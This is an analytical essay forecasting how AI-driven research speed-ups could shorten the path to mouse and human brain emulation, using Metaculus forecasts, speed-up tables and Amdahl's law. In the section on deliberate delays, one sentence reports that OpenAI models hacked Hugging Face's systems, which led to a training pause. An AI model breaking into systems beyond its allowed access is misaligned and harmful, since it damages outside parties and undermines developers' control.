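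In informal polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Some of the gap is exaggeration. METR (2026) explains in a survey of technical workers that people may use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, which inflates measures of speed. But some of the gap is probably real, because a faster worker still has to wait for computing power, colleagues and test results. AI research loses much of the individual gain to these delays, and a wet laboratory should lose more because it also has to wait for animals and chemical reactions.

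A 12-fold gain over the same 16 ECI points would just reach Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold. But even if the employees' gain is accurate, it falls short of the threshold, because they were using stronger models and their gain therefore covers more than 16 points.

### When might AI automate its own research?

Forecasters use different thresholds for automated AI research. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", as quoted by The Indian Express. Such a system could still depend on people to set its goals. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, considered a more demanding milestone in May 2026, when he gave a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028.

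*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures, has a "superhuman coder" arriving in March 2027. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply, which is a narrower achievement than automating research. The date is part of a scenario and is not a median forecast. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that METR's result puts Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario, and that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI can fully improve itself.

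The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for AGI. Its experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median date of 2050. Together, these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone could accept the 2050 median and still expect automated AI research by 2030, because improving software is only one of those occupations.

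The institute surveyed its experts in April and May 2026, before METR's findings. Those findings should move most forecasts earlier, but they don't justify extrapolating straight to full automation in 2027. METR saw no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year, but it is not confident in that conclusion. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. As of December 2026, 2029 is a reasonable central guess for AI that does most AI research with little human work, and there is a substantial chance that it arrives after 2033. This is a judgement, and a forecaster who distrusts company data could defend a date several years later.

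Deliberate delays could also affect the forecast. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late September the Associated Press reported a further pause in training OpenAI's latest models. Pauses of a few weeks barely change a forecast for 2029. The industry-wide slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September could move it by years, but President Trump rejected the idea of new rules.

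### What carries over to a laboratory

If the pace of AI progress doubled, an AI tool that neuroscientists would have received in four years might reach them in two. This wouldn't double the pace of neuroscience itself, because how much the tool helps depends on whether AI has improved at the things neuroscientists need.

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI researchers improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer. Software can quickly score every attempt to fit a brain model to a recording, but it can't quickly check whether the model has the right mechanism. In the simulated zebrafish experiment, for example, the search rejected the true circuit.

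Of the ways AI could speed up laboratory neuroscience, better analysis software has the most evidence behind it. R&D World reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5. These scores measure an AI agent's work on a computer, so they show little about hands-on laboratory work.

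Scientists' habits follow the same pattern. Anthropic classified 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026, and IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* compares them with how researchers usually spend their time.

| Task | Share of researchers' time | Share of research sessions in Claude's chat and Cowork tools |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% |
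| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% |
| Collecting data | 28.6% | 11.5% |

The shares of time allow a rough calculation. If task i takes a share sᵢ of the total and AI makes it fᵢ times faster, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / (s₁/f₁ + s₂/f₂ + …)

If AI made analysis, writing and hypothesis generation instantaneous but changed nothing else, research would go about twice as fast, because those tasks take 50.7% of working time. If AI also eliminated everything else except data collection, research would go 3.5 times as fast. These figures are averages over many fields, and a mouse laboratory probably spends a larger share of its time collecting data. They are also based on working hours, while forecasting a date requires calendar time.

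AI agents can also work as extra researchers. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. That is at least 60 times the number of people who work directly on brain emulation. An agent isn't equal to a researcher, but even a small part of that workforce could write software for every microscope in the field. Adding researchers brings diminishing returns, though. Economists often assume that the rate of discovery is proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries ten times as fast, provided laboratories can run the additional experiments.

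Choosing better experiments could save more time than analysing them faster. Consider a made-up study of plasticity in cultured neurons:

| Stage | Weeks now | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the experiment | 4 | 0.4 |
| Growing the neurons | 10 | 10 |
| Stimulating and imaging them | 4 | 2 |
| Analysing the results | 6 | 0.3 |
| Total | 24 | 12.7 |

Each round goes 1.9 times as fast, even though AI makes the design ten times faster and the analysis twenty times faster. But if researchers now need four rounds to find a rule, and AI chooses experiments well enough to find it in two, the project shrinks from 96 weeks to about 25, nearly a fourfold speed-up. Running many experiments in parallel can have the same effect if it replaces successive rounds.

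Robots help with the third stage. A robot can work all 168 hours of the week, compared with about 40 for a technician, so it could finish 4.2 times as much work at the same speed. But robots need standard plates and predictable samples, so pipetting and imaging are much easier to automate than surgery on a mouse. Simulation could replace some experiments, though it also depends on measurements.

### The case for a century of biology in a decade

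Amodei made the best-known case for a larger speed-up in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, roughly a tenfold acceleration. That period begins only once such AI exists. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner, able to direct experiments as well as analyse them.

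Amodei mainly argues that a small number of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology. Many of these are tools that people can apply to thousands of problems, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Amodei thinks more talented researchers could find such tools ten times as often. As evidence, he notes that the same scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters. He also argues that some discoveries could have come much earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes.

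This argument applies fairly well to brain emulation. For example, reading synapse strengths from preserved tissue could save more work than any speedup in recording.

Amodei also lists limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around some of these over time. He chose the tenfold figure with such limits in mind, so it would be a mistake to discount it further for all of them. But the figure is an AI company head's intuition about biology as a whole rather than an estimate for experiments on mice.

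In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought reach a similar conclusion from the growth of research effort. They estimate that AI's research effort grows about 25-fold a year, while humanity's grows by a few per cent. Once the two are comparable, total effort would rise far faster than it ever has, and they think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. Their calculation is a good reason to expect an acceleration somewhere, but it is a weaker guide to neuroscience, which also needs animals and microscopes, and the supply of those would grow much more slowly.

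### Weak links, failed steps and slow adoption

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that weak links will hold back growth for a long time. Most work consists of tasks that all have to get done, so the slowest ones limit the result even if AI does the others almost perfectly. In the example, the ten weeks spent growing neurons are such a link. Even if every other step took no time, each round would be only 2.4 times as fast.

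Jones's argument is strongest when the list of tasks is fixed. Scientists can sometimes find a substitute for a slow task, as they did with expansion microscopy. AI could find more substitutes, but each would need years of development and testing before it affected a schedule.

Schons objects that AI's gains are unlikely to multiply across a pipeline with dozens of sequential steps, each of which can fail. He thinks chemistry, physics and hands-on skill limit the pace, and that new discoveries could make the job bigger. For example, modellers might find that they need labels for hundreds of molecules, rather than a few, to describe a neuron.

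He is right about speed but less clearly right about failures. If a procedure has 30 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole procedure works only 21% of the time. If AI spots problems early and raises each step to 99%, the procedure works 74% of the time. The average number of attempts falls from 4.7 to 1.4, more than a threefold gain, because these small improvements do multiply. Repeated failure is a real problem in this field. Schons reports that the Harvard, Janelia and Google team made hundreds of attempts before it recorded and scanned the same zebrafish. It is unknown how many of those failures AI could have prevented.

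Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different problem in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that people and organisations take years or decades to adopt a new technology after it becomes capable, as factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. This applies to science too. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists, of whom 81% had tried AI chatbots for research but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

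Adoption by one in five is quite fast for tools about a year old, though, and a brain emulation project doesn't need every scientist to adopt them. A few well-funded laboratories could build their methods around AI from the start. They would still depend on suppliers, animal-research committees and regulators that work at the ordinary pace, so slow adoption would probably delay such a project by months at each stage rather than by decades overall.

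### What laboratories have measured

The best-controlled test of AI assistance in laboratory work found no clear benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either internet access alone or internet access plus AI models. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the main sequence, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but neither difference was statistically significant.

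So few people finished the trial that it could easily have missed a useful effect. The participants were also beginners, using models from mid-2025. An expert with a 2026 model might gain more from advice, or might gain less because the hard part is manual skill. The trial supports Schons's point about practical skill, but it doesn't measure how much AI would speed up the work of professional neuroscientists.

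AI has done better where robots carry out the work. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how OpenAI connected its model to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. Over six rounds, the model designed more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%, though people still handled the reagents. This task suits automation unusually well because the reactions are small and quick, and a machine can measure how much protein each one makes. Experiments on mice that take weeks to train allow far fewer rounds of trial and error.

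Two AI-assisted discoveries from 2025 show where the time goes:

- Google's *Towards an AI co-scientist* describes a system that proposes hypotheses. It took two days to suggest how certain pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species, matching an unpublished answer that a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. The team had published an important clue in 2023, and the system had no need to run the experiments that confirmed the answer.
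- FutureHouse's *Robin* describes a system that suggested an existing glaucoma drug, ripasudil, for a common cause of blindness. The work took about two and a half months from start to paper. The AI chose the experiments and analysed the data, while people did all the bench work, and the evidence came from cells rather than patients.

In both cases AI shortened the search for an idea, possibly by a lot. Neither had a comparison group, and people are more likely to publicise successes than failures. The cases are therefore evidence that a large speed-up in choosing experiments is possible, but not that it is typical.

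### Speed-up factors for each kind of work

The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence. They compare the pace of laboratory work using AI with that of a typical laboratory in late 2026. The middle column covers laboratories that make good use of AI about as capable as today's, and the next column covers AI that can do the intellectual work of skilled researchers.

| Kind of work | Today's AI, used well | AI equal to skilled researchers | Main limit |
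|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis, programming and model fitting | 1.5–3 | 10–100 | Computing power, checking against new data |
| Choosing experiments (fewer rounds) | 1–1.3 | 1.5–4 | Surprises that only experiments reveal |
| Routine bench work and imaging | 1–1.5 | 2–10 | Robots and microscopes |
| Designing and building instruments | 1–1.3 | 2–5 | Parts, prototypes and testing |
| Surgery and recording in live animals | 1–1.1 | 1–3 | Manual skill, animal welfare |
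| Growing cells, training animals, chemical reactions | 1 | 1–1.5 | Biology and chemistry |
| Approvals, hiring and purchasing | 1–1.1 | 1–2 | Other people's decisions |
| Whole programme of animal experiments | 1.1–1.5 | 2–5 | The slowest steps above |

Only the first row is based on much measurement, and even those numbers come mostly from AI companies. The range for a whole programme follows from the worked example, in which faster rounds alone gave a factor of 1.9 and halving the number of rounds raised it to nearly four. Fewer failures could bring it to five. Amodei's factor of ten is possible if AI invents methods that replace slow steps, but a forecaster who relies on it should name those steps. To use the table, a forecaster should divide the number of months in each part of the schedule by that part's factor and add the results.

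## How long after AI surpasses human researchers would emulation take?

A mouse emulation could plausibly follow two to eight years after AI surpasses human researchers, if somebody funds the work immediately. A human emulation would probably take a decade or more. Published estimates range from about one year to about forty, largely because their starting points differ. The shortest assumes that superintelligent AI is already working on the problem with $10 billion to spend. The longest starts from AI that can do what some people can do and includes any years in which nobody works on emulation.

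### Why most people expect AI first

In October 2025, 434 Metaculus users answering *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave a 1% chance that emulation will produce the first human-level digital intelligence, down from 1.5% that January. A year later, Metaculus users gave a 0.5% chance that mind uploading will happen before AGI.

The simplest reason is that the same users' median date for the first general AI is November 2030, and a map of a whole mouse brain will probably not exist by then, let alone a map of a human one.

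Partial progress towards emulation could also help AI developers first. A commenter in *I think you’re overly confident that WBE would be irrelevant* concludes that emulation could beat brain-inspired AI only if its builders did not understand the brain's algorithms.

Copying the brain without understanding it might avoid this. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* attributes the view that this could work to Dalrymple, who once planned to map the worm's responses, and to the economist Robin Hanson, though its author isn't sure this is what they meant. The author spends whole days on questions such as why certain neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex have receptors for oxytocin. A team that only copies the brain could skip such questions until its emulation malfunctioned. The team would then have to find the fault without knowing what the circuit was supposed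 to do, which could take a long time.

A minority still takes emulation seriously as a route to AGI. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI will come "this decade or bust". If the current growth in computing power ends without producing AGI, AI might progress more slowly, which would give emulation time to catch up. A long international halt to AI development would have a similar effect. Even then, Manifold's traders put the chance of a human upload before 2053 below 50%.

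### A timetable of about a year

The most detailed estimate of a short delay is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (djbinder, 2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong. It is also the source of the informal 2026 estimates of what scanning and running a human brain would take. The author assumes that superintelligent AI makes tracing and proofreading nearly free and designs experiments far better than people do. The remaining work is mostly physical and falls into three stages.

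| Stage | Months | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the functional rules | 3–12 | Two to four batches of neurons, each of which needs one to three months to mature |
| Validating on mice | 2–4 | Scanning at least one brain, emulating it and checking its behaviour, probably once or twice |
| Scanning a human | 2–4 | Preparing, imaging and reconstructing one brain |

Functional rules, as djbinder uses the term, describe both how neurons respond and how they change with experience. In the best case, molecular simulations replace most of the experiments, so two batches of neurons are enough, one to derive the rules and one to check them.

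These stages mostly have to happen in order. Researchers can learn little from a test on a mouse until they have some rules to put into the emulation, and they shouldn't destroy a human brain to scan it until the method has worked on a mouse. But some of the work can overlap. In djbinder's plan, researchers scan mouse brains and build microscopes while still working out the rules.

The memo gives a total of about six months "at the very optimistic end", although its shortest times for the three stages add up to seven months and its longest to 20. djbinder thinks the work could easily take more than 12 months, and elsewhere suggests that emulation might come several years after AGI. One year is therefore closer to the memo's minimum than to its central forecast.

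That is still a very short time for such a hard target. djbinder wants an emulation of a particular person that can keep learning, and thinks Schons's dates apply to an easier target, an emulation of a generic human that cannot learn.

### Where the timetable is too short

If scanning a human brain takes 16,000 microscope-years, finishing in four months requires 48,000 microscopes, and finishing in two requires 96,000. At $250,000 each, the top of djbinder's price range for fast light-sheet microscopes, 48,000 would cost $12 billion. The memo's $10 billion is therefore about right for the four-month scan, provided that someone first makes these microscopes sharp enough to trace every neuron.

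Manufacturing the microscopes could take longer than learning the rules. Suppose factories make 300 comparable microscopes a year today. They would need just over two years to make 48,000 if output doubled every three months, and nearly four years if it doubled every six. djbinder says the microscopes are simple and expects the supply of parts to be the main constraint, so a determined government might build them faster. But the plan works only if they are ready within about a year, roughly when mouse validation ends.

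This also affects how much preparation can help. djbinder estimates that all the field's work before AGI would bring a human emulation forward by half a month if AGI is three years away, and by three months if it is 20 years away. djbinder reasons that AI will soon surpass most of the earlier intellectual work, and that scanning doesn't determine the finish date. If microscopes do determine it, a factory that already makes good ones could save years.

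X-rays might avoid the need for so many microscopes. A contributor to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* cites an estimate by Logan Collins that the intense X-rays from a particle accelerator could scan a human brain in about a year and a mouse brain in a few hours. djbinder is sceptical because researchers have used the most relevant X-ray method only on specks of tissue tens of microns across, at a pace that would take millions of years to scan a human brain. Collins's figure is a projection, so it doesn't directly contradict djbinder's, but it would require a million-fold improvement that hasn't been demonstrated and is too speculative to plan around.

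The timetable also allows for few failures. The midpoints of the three stages add up to 13.5 months. Suppose each attempt at a stage takes that stage's midpoint. If half of attempts succeed, the average total doubles to 27 months, and if a third succeed, it triples to more than three years. No one has yet faithfully emulated a worm, so these odds don't seem pessimistic for a first attempt at emulating any mammal.

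A well-funded project could try several methods at once. If four teams prepare mouse brains in different ways and each independently has an even chance of success, there is a 94% chance that at least one will succeed. But the most serious failures probably wouldn't be independent. For example, if every team overlooked the same molecule, all four emulations would fail.

Testing whether the emulation learns like a real mouse also takes time. Researchers can collect the comparison data from real mice in advance, and a simulated month might take only six days to run. But each time the emulation fails the test, they may have to grow another batch of neurons for new experiments, so four failures could add a year.

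The plan also ends with the human scan, leaving no stage for running the human emulation, finding its faults and fixing them. Elsewhere in the memo, djbinder warns that an uploaded person might turn out to be effectively drunk or insane, and suggests that a cautious team might test the method on monkeys first. A monkey stage and a year of repairs would roughly double the timetable even if everything else went well.

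I would be surprised by a human emulation within two years, even if such AI and the money were available at the start. The memo makes a good case that nothing in the chemistry requires decades, but it underestimates the time needed to build equipment and recover from mistakes.

### What forecasters expect five years after AGI

In November 2025, 76 people had answered will_aldred's Metaculus question about whether human mind uploading will have happened by five years after AGI, and they put the chance at 1%. By late October 2026, 85 people had answered and the chance had risen to 4.5%. A few new participants could account for the change. But forecasters also came to expect AGI sooner during that year, which leaves less time for neuroscience to advance beforehand, so the higher chance may mean that they now expect more help from AI.

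People often measure the delay by comparing separate forecasts for AI and emulation. The fairest comparison uses forecasts from the same time, and in October 2025 they were these:

| | First general AI (Metaculus) | Full human emulation (Metaculus) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | October 2028 | January 2042 | 13 years |
| Median | June 2033 | November 2073 | 40 years |
| Upper quartile | June 2045 | 2207 | About 160 years |

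Using the newer AI date of November 2030 with the old emulation date would widen the median gap to 43 years, but the emulation forecast may have changed too.

The difference between the median dates for AI and emulation isn't the median delay between them. About 1,800 people forecast the AI date and 173 the emulation date, and many of them may never have considered both. The gap also varies greatly across the distribution. If early AI tends to bring early emulation, the 13-year gap is a better guide to a world in which AI arrives soon.

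The conditional forecast doesn't imply a 40-year delay either. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of a human emulation before 2042, but only about a 1% chance of uploading within five years of AGI. If both questions mean roughly the same thing by emulation, there must be at least a 24% chance that emulation arrives before 2042 but more than five years after AGI. That would require AGI before 2037, which has perhaps a 60% chance according to the forecasts. So if AGI arrives before 2037, emulation before 2042 has about a 40% chance (24/60).

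Taken together, the forecasters' answers fit a delay of roughly five to fifteen years in many of the scenarios where AGI comes early, though many of them would probably reject that estimate if they saw it.

Amodei took a similar view in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called uploading almost certainly possible in principle but thought it would probably take longer than the five to ten years after powerful AI that the essay covers, even though he expected progress in biology to accelerate.

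### Why do they doubt it will happen quickly?

Forecasters' other answers suggest that they aren't underestimating how much AI will speed up science. In November 2025, the page for will_aldred's question showed a 65% chance that radical life extension will be widely available five years after AGI, a bold forecast given that the treatment would presumably need long clinical trials. By October 2026, Metaculus users expected the world economy to be growing by 7.4% a year five years after AGI, more than twice its recent pace. They apparently expect a large acceleration but still consider uploading unlikely.

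They might instead doubt that AGI will be much better than people at research. The criteria for Metaculus's general AI date support this reading. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies those criteria, at least some humans can complete every task, and one task is a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose the machine. An AI could pass without being able to design a better microscope than an expert could. The memo, by contrast, counts from the arrival of superintelligence.

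This difference in definitions probably explains only part of the disagreement, since the typical forecaster expects superintelligence soon. Metaculus puts the median date for an earlier milestone, "weakly general" AI, at September 2027 and the median wait from there to superintelligence at 28 months. Adding these medians gives a rough estimate of January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median for general AI. But the upper quartile for the wait is almost ten years, so the forecast also gives about a 25% chance of a slow transition.

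Doubt that anyone will pay for emulation seems a better explanation. People who have superhuman AI don't need emulations as workers. djbinder shares this doubt. The one-year timetable describes how fast a well-funded project could go, but djbinder argues in the rest of the memo that there is little reason to fund one. Metaculus users do expect demand once someone has paid for the first emulation. If a human is emulated by 2100, their median forecast for the most people uploaded in any five-year period is about 94,000.

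Extinction can't explain much. The questions in Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) assume that AGI doesn't cause it unless they state otherwise.

An ordinary schedule, without serious setbacks, could also lead to a low probability. Suppose AI needs one year after AGI to become clearly better than neuroscientists, and a funder takes two more years to commit. If building the microscopes and learning the rules then takes two years, and the mouse tests, human scan and repairs take a year each, emulation arrives eight years after AGI, three years past the five-year mark. A forecaster can therefore accept much of djbinder's reasoning and still agree with the 4.5%.

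The 40-year gap is harder to defend if AI surpasses human researchers. It would require a long period without funding, a ban, or a biological obstacle that neither experiments nor better tools could overcome. Each is possible, but together they don't seem likely enough to make 40 years the central estimate. *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the announcement of the series, advises readers to examine forecasters' reasoning on some long-term questions before giving their numbers much weight.

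### Mice and people

The conditional forecast covers only human emulation, so it is little help in estimating how soon a mouse emulation would follow AGI. Building enough microscopes is much easier for a mouse. At the speed djbinder assumes for the human scan, a mouse brain would take about seven microscope-years, so 80 microscopes could image it in a month. On djbinder's timetable, a working mouse emulation would arrive after 5 to 16 months.

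The speed-up factors for laboratory work give a slower estimate. With today's methods, a funded project might spend five to seven years mapping the brain and another three fitting and testing a frozen, generic model. If AI makes the whole programme two to five times faster, those eight to ten years shrink to between two and five. The other ranges below rest on similar reasoning but less evidence. They are judgements about how long the work would take once AI outperforms human researchers and a project is funded.

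| Milestone | Years of work | What adds time |
|---|---|---|
| Generic mouse, frozen | 2–5 | Scanning a whole brain, fitting typical cell properties |
| Generic mouse, learning | 3–8 | Plasticity experiments, long tests of memory |
| Individual mouse, learning | 4–12 | Reading each synapse's strength from dead tissue |
| Generic human, learning | 6–20 | Mass-producing microscopes, checking that the rules hold in people |
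| Individual human, learning | 8–30 | Preserving one person's memories and character |

Going from a generic emulation to an individual one should be easier for mice than for people. Laboratory mice of one inbred strain are almost identical genetically, so plasticity rules worked out on some of them should fit the others. People vary more, and djbinder notes that changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. An emulation with a person's wiring but somebody else's chemistry might keep that person's memories and gradually develop a different personality.

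How much work a second upload takes depends on how researchers get the rules. If they can calculate the rules by simulating molecules, they could read the new person's genome, work out that person's proteins and run the same calculation again, so they would need little beyond a new scan. If the rules come from experiments, researchers may have to grow new neurons for people with different genes, wait for the neurons to mature and repeat at least some of the tests.

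## How can these estimates be combined into a dated forecast?

A simple way to get a date is to list the remaining steps, divide the time each would take at today's pace by its speed-up factor, and add the results. With the illustrative inputs below, if AI starts speeding up the research in 2031, the date for a generic mouse emulation moves from 2047 to late 2036. Allowing for the possibility of late funding, no funding or failure delays the median date to late 2046.

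### Divide each step, then add

Suppose a project has several steps that must happen one after another, and from date A, AI makes step i go fᵢ times faster. If rᵢ is the number of years of step i still to do at date A, measured at today's pace, the project finishes at

T = A + r₁/f₁ + r₂/f₂ + …

A is the date when the speed-ups reach neuroscience laboratories, which could be after AI automates its own research. If AI automates its own research in 2029 and laboratories need two years to adopt the resulting systems, A is 2031.

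The example is a generic mouse emulation that can learn. It assumes a project with full funding from the start of 2027.

| Step | Years at today's pace | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| Functional rules: how neurons respond and learn | 10 | 5 |
| Scanning: preparing, imaging and tracing a brain | 5 | 2 |
| Validation: running the emulation, comparing it with live mice, fixing faults | 5 | 2.5 |

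These numbers are illustrative. The scanning time is close to those in published plans, and the factors fall within the ranges already suggested for laboratory work. The ten years allowed for working out the functional rules is a guess, because nobody has done this for any mammal.

Without AI, the steps take 20 years and the emulation arrives at the start of 2047. If the speed-ups begin at the start of 2031, the project has already done four of the ten years of work on functional rules. The rest takes

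6/5 + 5/2 + 5/2.5 = 1.2 + 2.5 + 2 = 5.7 years

and the emulation arrives in late 2036. If the speed-ups begin at the start of 2041, only one year of scanning and the validation remain. They take 1/2 + 5/2.5 = 2.5 years, so the date is mid-2043.

A ten-year delay in the speed-ups therefore postpones completion by a little under seven years, because the project keeps working in the meantime. Each year of delay postpones completion by 1 − 1/f years, where f is the speed-up factor for the step under way. This is 0.8 years during the work on functional rules and 0.5 years during scanning.

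This model adds the times because it assumes that each step starts only after the previous one is finished, whereas Sandberg's model takes the latest of three dates.

### Amdahl's law

The formula is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains when they speed up one part of it. If that part takes a fraction p of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole program speeds up by

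S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) gives the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Even if that function took no time, the program would run only four times as fast. The law grew out of Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument that engineers should improve individual processors because adding more would bring diminishing returns.

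The same limit applies to AI's help with research and engineering. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) describes a hypothetical chip-design project that spends a fifth of its time producing candidate designs. AI that did this 20 times faster would speed up the project by a factor of only 1.235, and infinitely fast AI would raise that to 1.25.

In the mouse example, the functional rules make up 38% of the work left in 2031 but take 21% of the remaining time. Scanning makes up 31% of the work but takes 44% of the time, because AI speeds it up least. If AI could finish the functional rules instantly in 2031, the emulation would arrive in mid-2035, just 1.2 years earlier. Instant scanning would bring it forward to early 2034. Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across the pipeline, and in this formula they don't, because speeding up one step doesn't shorten the others.

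A single factor for each step can still be too generous. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, separate the time that AI can compress from the time that biology fixes:

total time = compressible time / speed-up factor + fixed time

Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of intellectual work and 12 months of laboratory work, including three months that nobody can shorten. They assume that very advanced AI makes the intellectual work 100 times faster and the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster. The project then takes 3.6 months, and the three fixed months make up 83% of the total, up from 8%.

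Those factors come from the better results researchers have reported for particular tasks, so they are a poor guide to whole projects. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about them, and seven thought the factor for carrying out experiments was too high.

Fixed time also limits how much further improvements in AI can shorten the work. In the mouse example, the five years of validation might include one year of waiting for mice to grow and learn, while the other four years of work go four times as fast. Validation then takes two years, the same as if all five years were divided by a single factor of 2.5. If better AI doubled the speed of everything except the waiting, it would save six months, but doubling the single factor would overstate the saving as a year.

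Some people think arguments from Amdahl's law underestimate AI. In the LessWrong debate on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one participant supposes that AI gives little help with ten of the 200 activities involved in AI research. If those ten make up 1% of the work, the research as a whole can't go more than 100 times faster. Another participant imagines evolution predicting that humans couldn't build a flying machine far heavier than any bird within a thousand years, because evolution takes millions. Humans built one with methods that didn't need millions of years.

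This is a fair objection to treating the list of steps as permanent. In the formula, a new method would reduce a step's years of work, not raise its speed-up factor, and developing and testing the method would become a separate step.

AI could also improve the emulation without bringing its date forward much. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to work with AI, cites Gustafson's law as a counterpoint because people can use extra capacity to do more in the same time. A team that uses AI for analysis might study ten times as many types of neuron and finish in the same year as it would have without AI.

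### What moves the date most

The table changes one input at a time, starting from the version in which the speed-ups begin in 2031 and the emulation arrives in late 2036.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Nobody funds the project | No emulation |
| The project starts in 2037, not 2027 | 6.8 years later |
| The speed-ups begin in 2041, not 2031 | 6.8 years later |
| Every step needs 50% more work | 3.25 years later |
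| Scanning needs ten years of work, not five | 2.5 years later |
| Functional rules need 20 years of work, not ten | 2 years later |
| Validation needs ten years of work, not five | 2 years later |
| The scanning factor doubles to 4 | 1.25 years earlier |
| The validation factor doubles to 5 | 1 year earlier |
| The functional-rules factor doubles to 10 | 0.6 years earlier |

Funding and the date of the speed-ups affect the forecast most. The exact order depends on the size of each change, and a ten-year delay in funding and a doubling of the scanning factor may not be equally likely.

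The functional rules are the hardest step to estimate. If they take 20 years instead of ten, the forecast date is ten years later without AI, but only two years later if the speed-ups begin in 2031. The delay is that short only if AI makes this work about five times as fast. If AI made it just 1.5 times as fast, the delay would be 6.7 years.

Starting funding in 2031 instead of 2027 delays the emulation by less than ten months, because AI could do those four years of work on functional rules in 0.8 years. Once the speed-ups have begun, each year spent waiting for funding delays the emulation by a full year.

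A funder who expects AI to help soon should therefore begin with the work that AI will speed up least. If the project started with scanning in 2027 and worked out the functional rules afterwards, the emulation would arrive in mid-2035, more than a year earlier. The risk is that the functional rules turn out to depend on a molecule that the scan didn't record.

The row with 50% more work reflects the usual tendency of projects to overrun. If every step grows by that much, the date without AI slips from 2047 to 2057, and the date with AI speed-ups starting in 2031 slips from late 2036 to the end of 2039. A participant in the LessWrong debate argued that overruns cancel out because they lengthen the schedules with and without AI alike, which is true of the ratio between the schedules but not of the dates.

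### From one date to a distribution

No project had full funding by the end of 2026, so a realistic forecast has to include later starts. The next table gives an arrival date and an illustrative probability for each of six combinations of a start date and a date for the speed-ups.

| | Project starts in 2029 (40%) | Project starts in 2037 (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-ups from 2031 (60%) | Early 2037 | Mid-2043 |
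| Speed-ups from 2041 (25%) | Mid-2044 | Late 2046 |
| No speed-ups in time (15%) | 2049 | 2057 |

In the remaining 20% of cases, nobody pays for the project in time to finish before 2060. A project with funding could also fail, perhaps because mouse brains turn out to need molecular detail that nobody can measure. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the method works roughly as planned. The chance of an emulation in early 2037 is then 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.75, or 18%. Working out the other five combinations in the same way gives the cumulative chances:

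| Before the start of | Chance of a generic mouse emulation that learns |
|---|---|
| 2040 | 18% |
| 2045 | 44% |
| 2050 | 56% |
| 2060 | 60% |

The median is late 2046, ten years after the date in the worked example. Among only the cases that succeed, it is mid-2043, so a forecaster should say which median a published date refers to.

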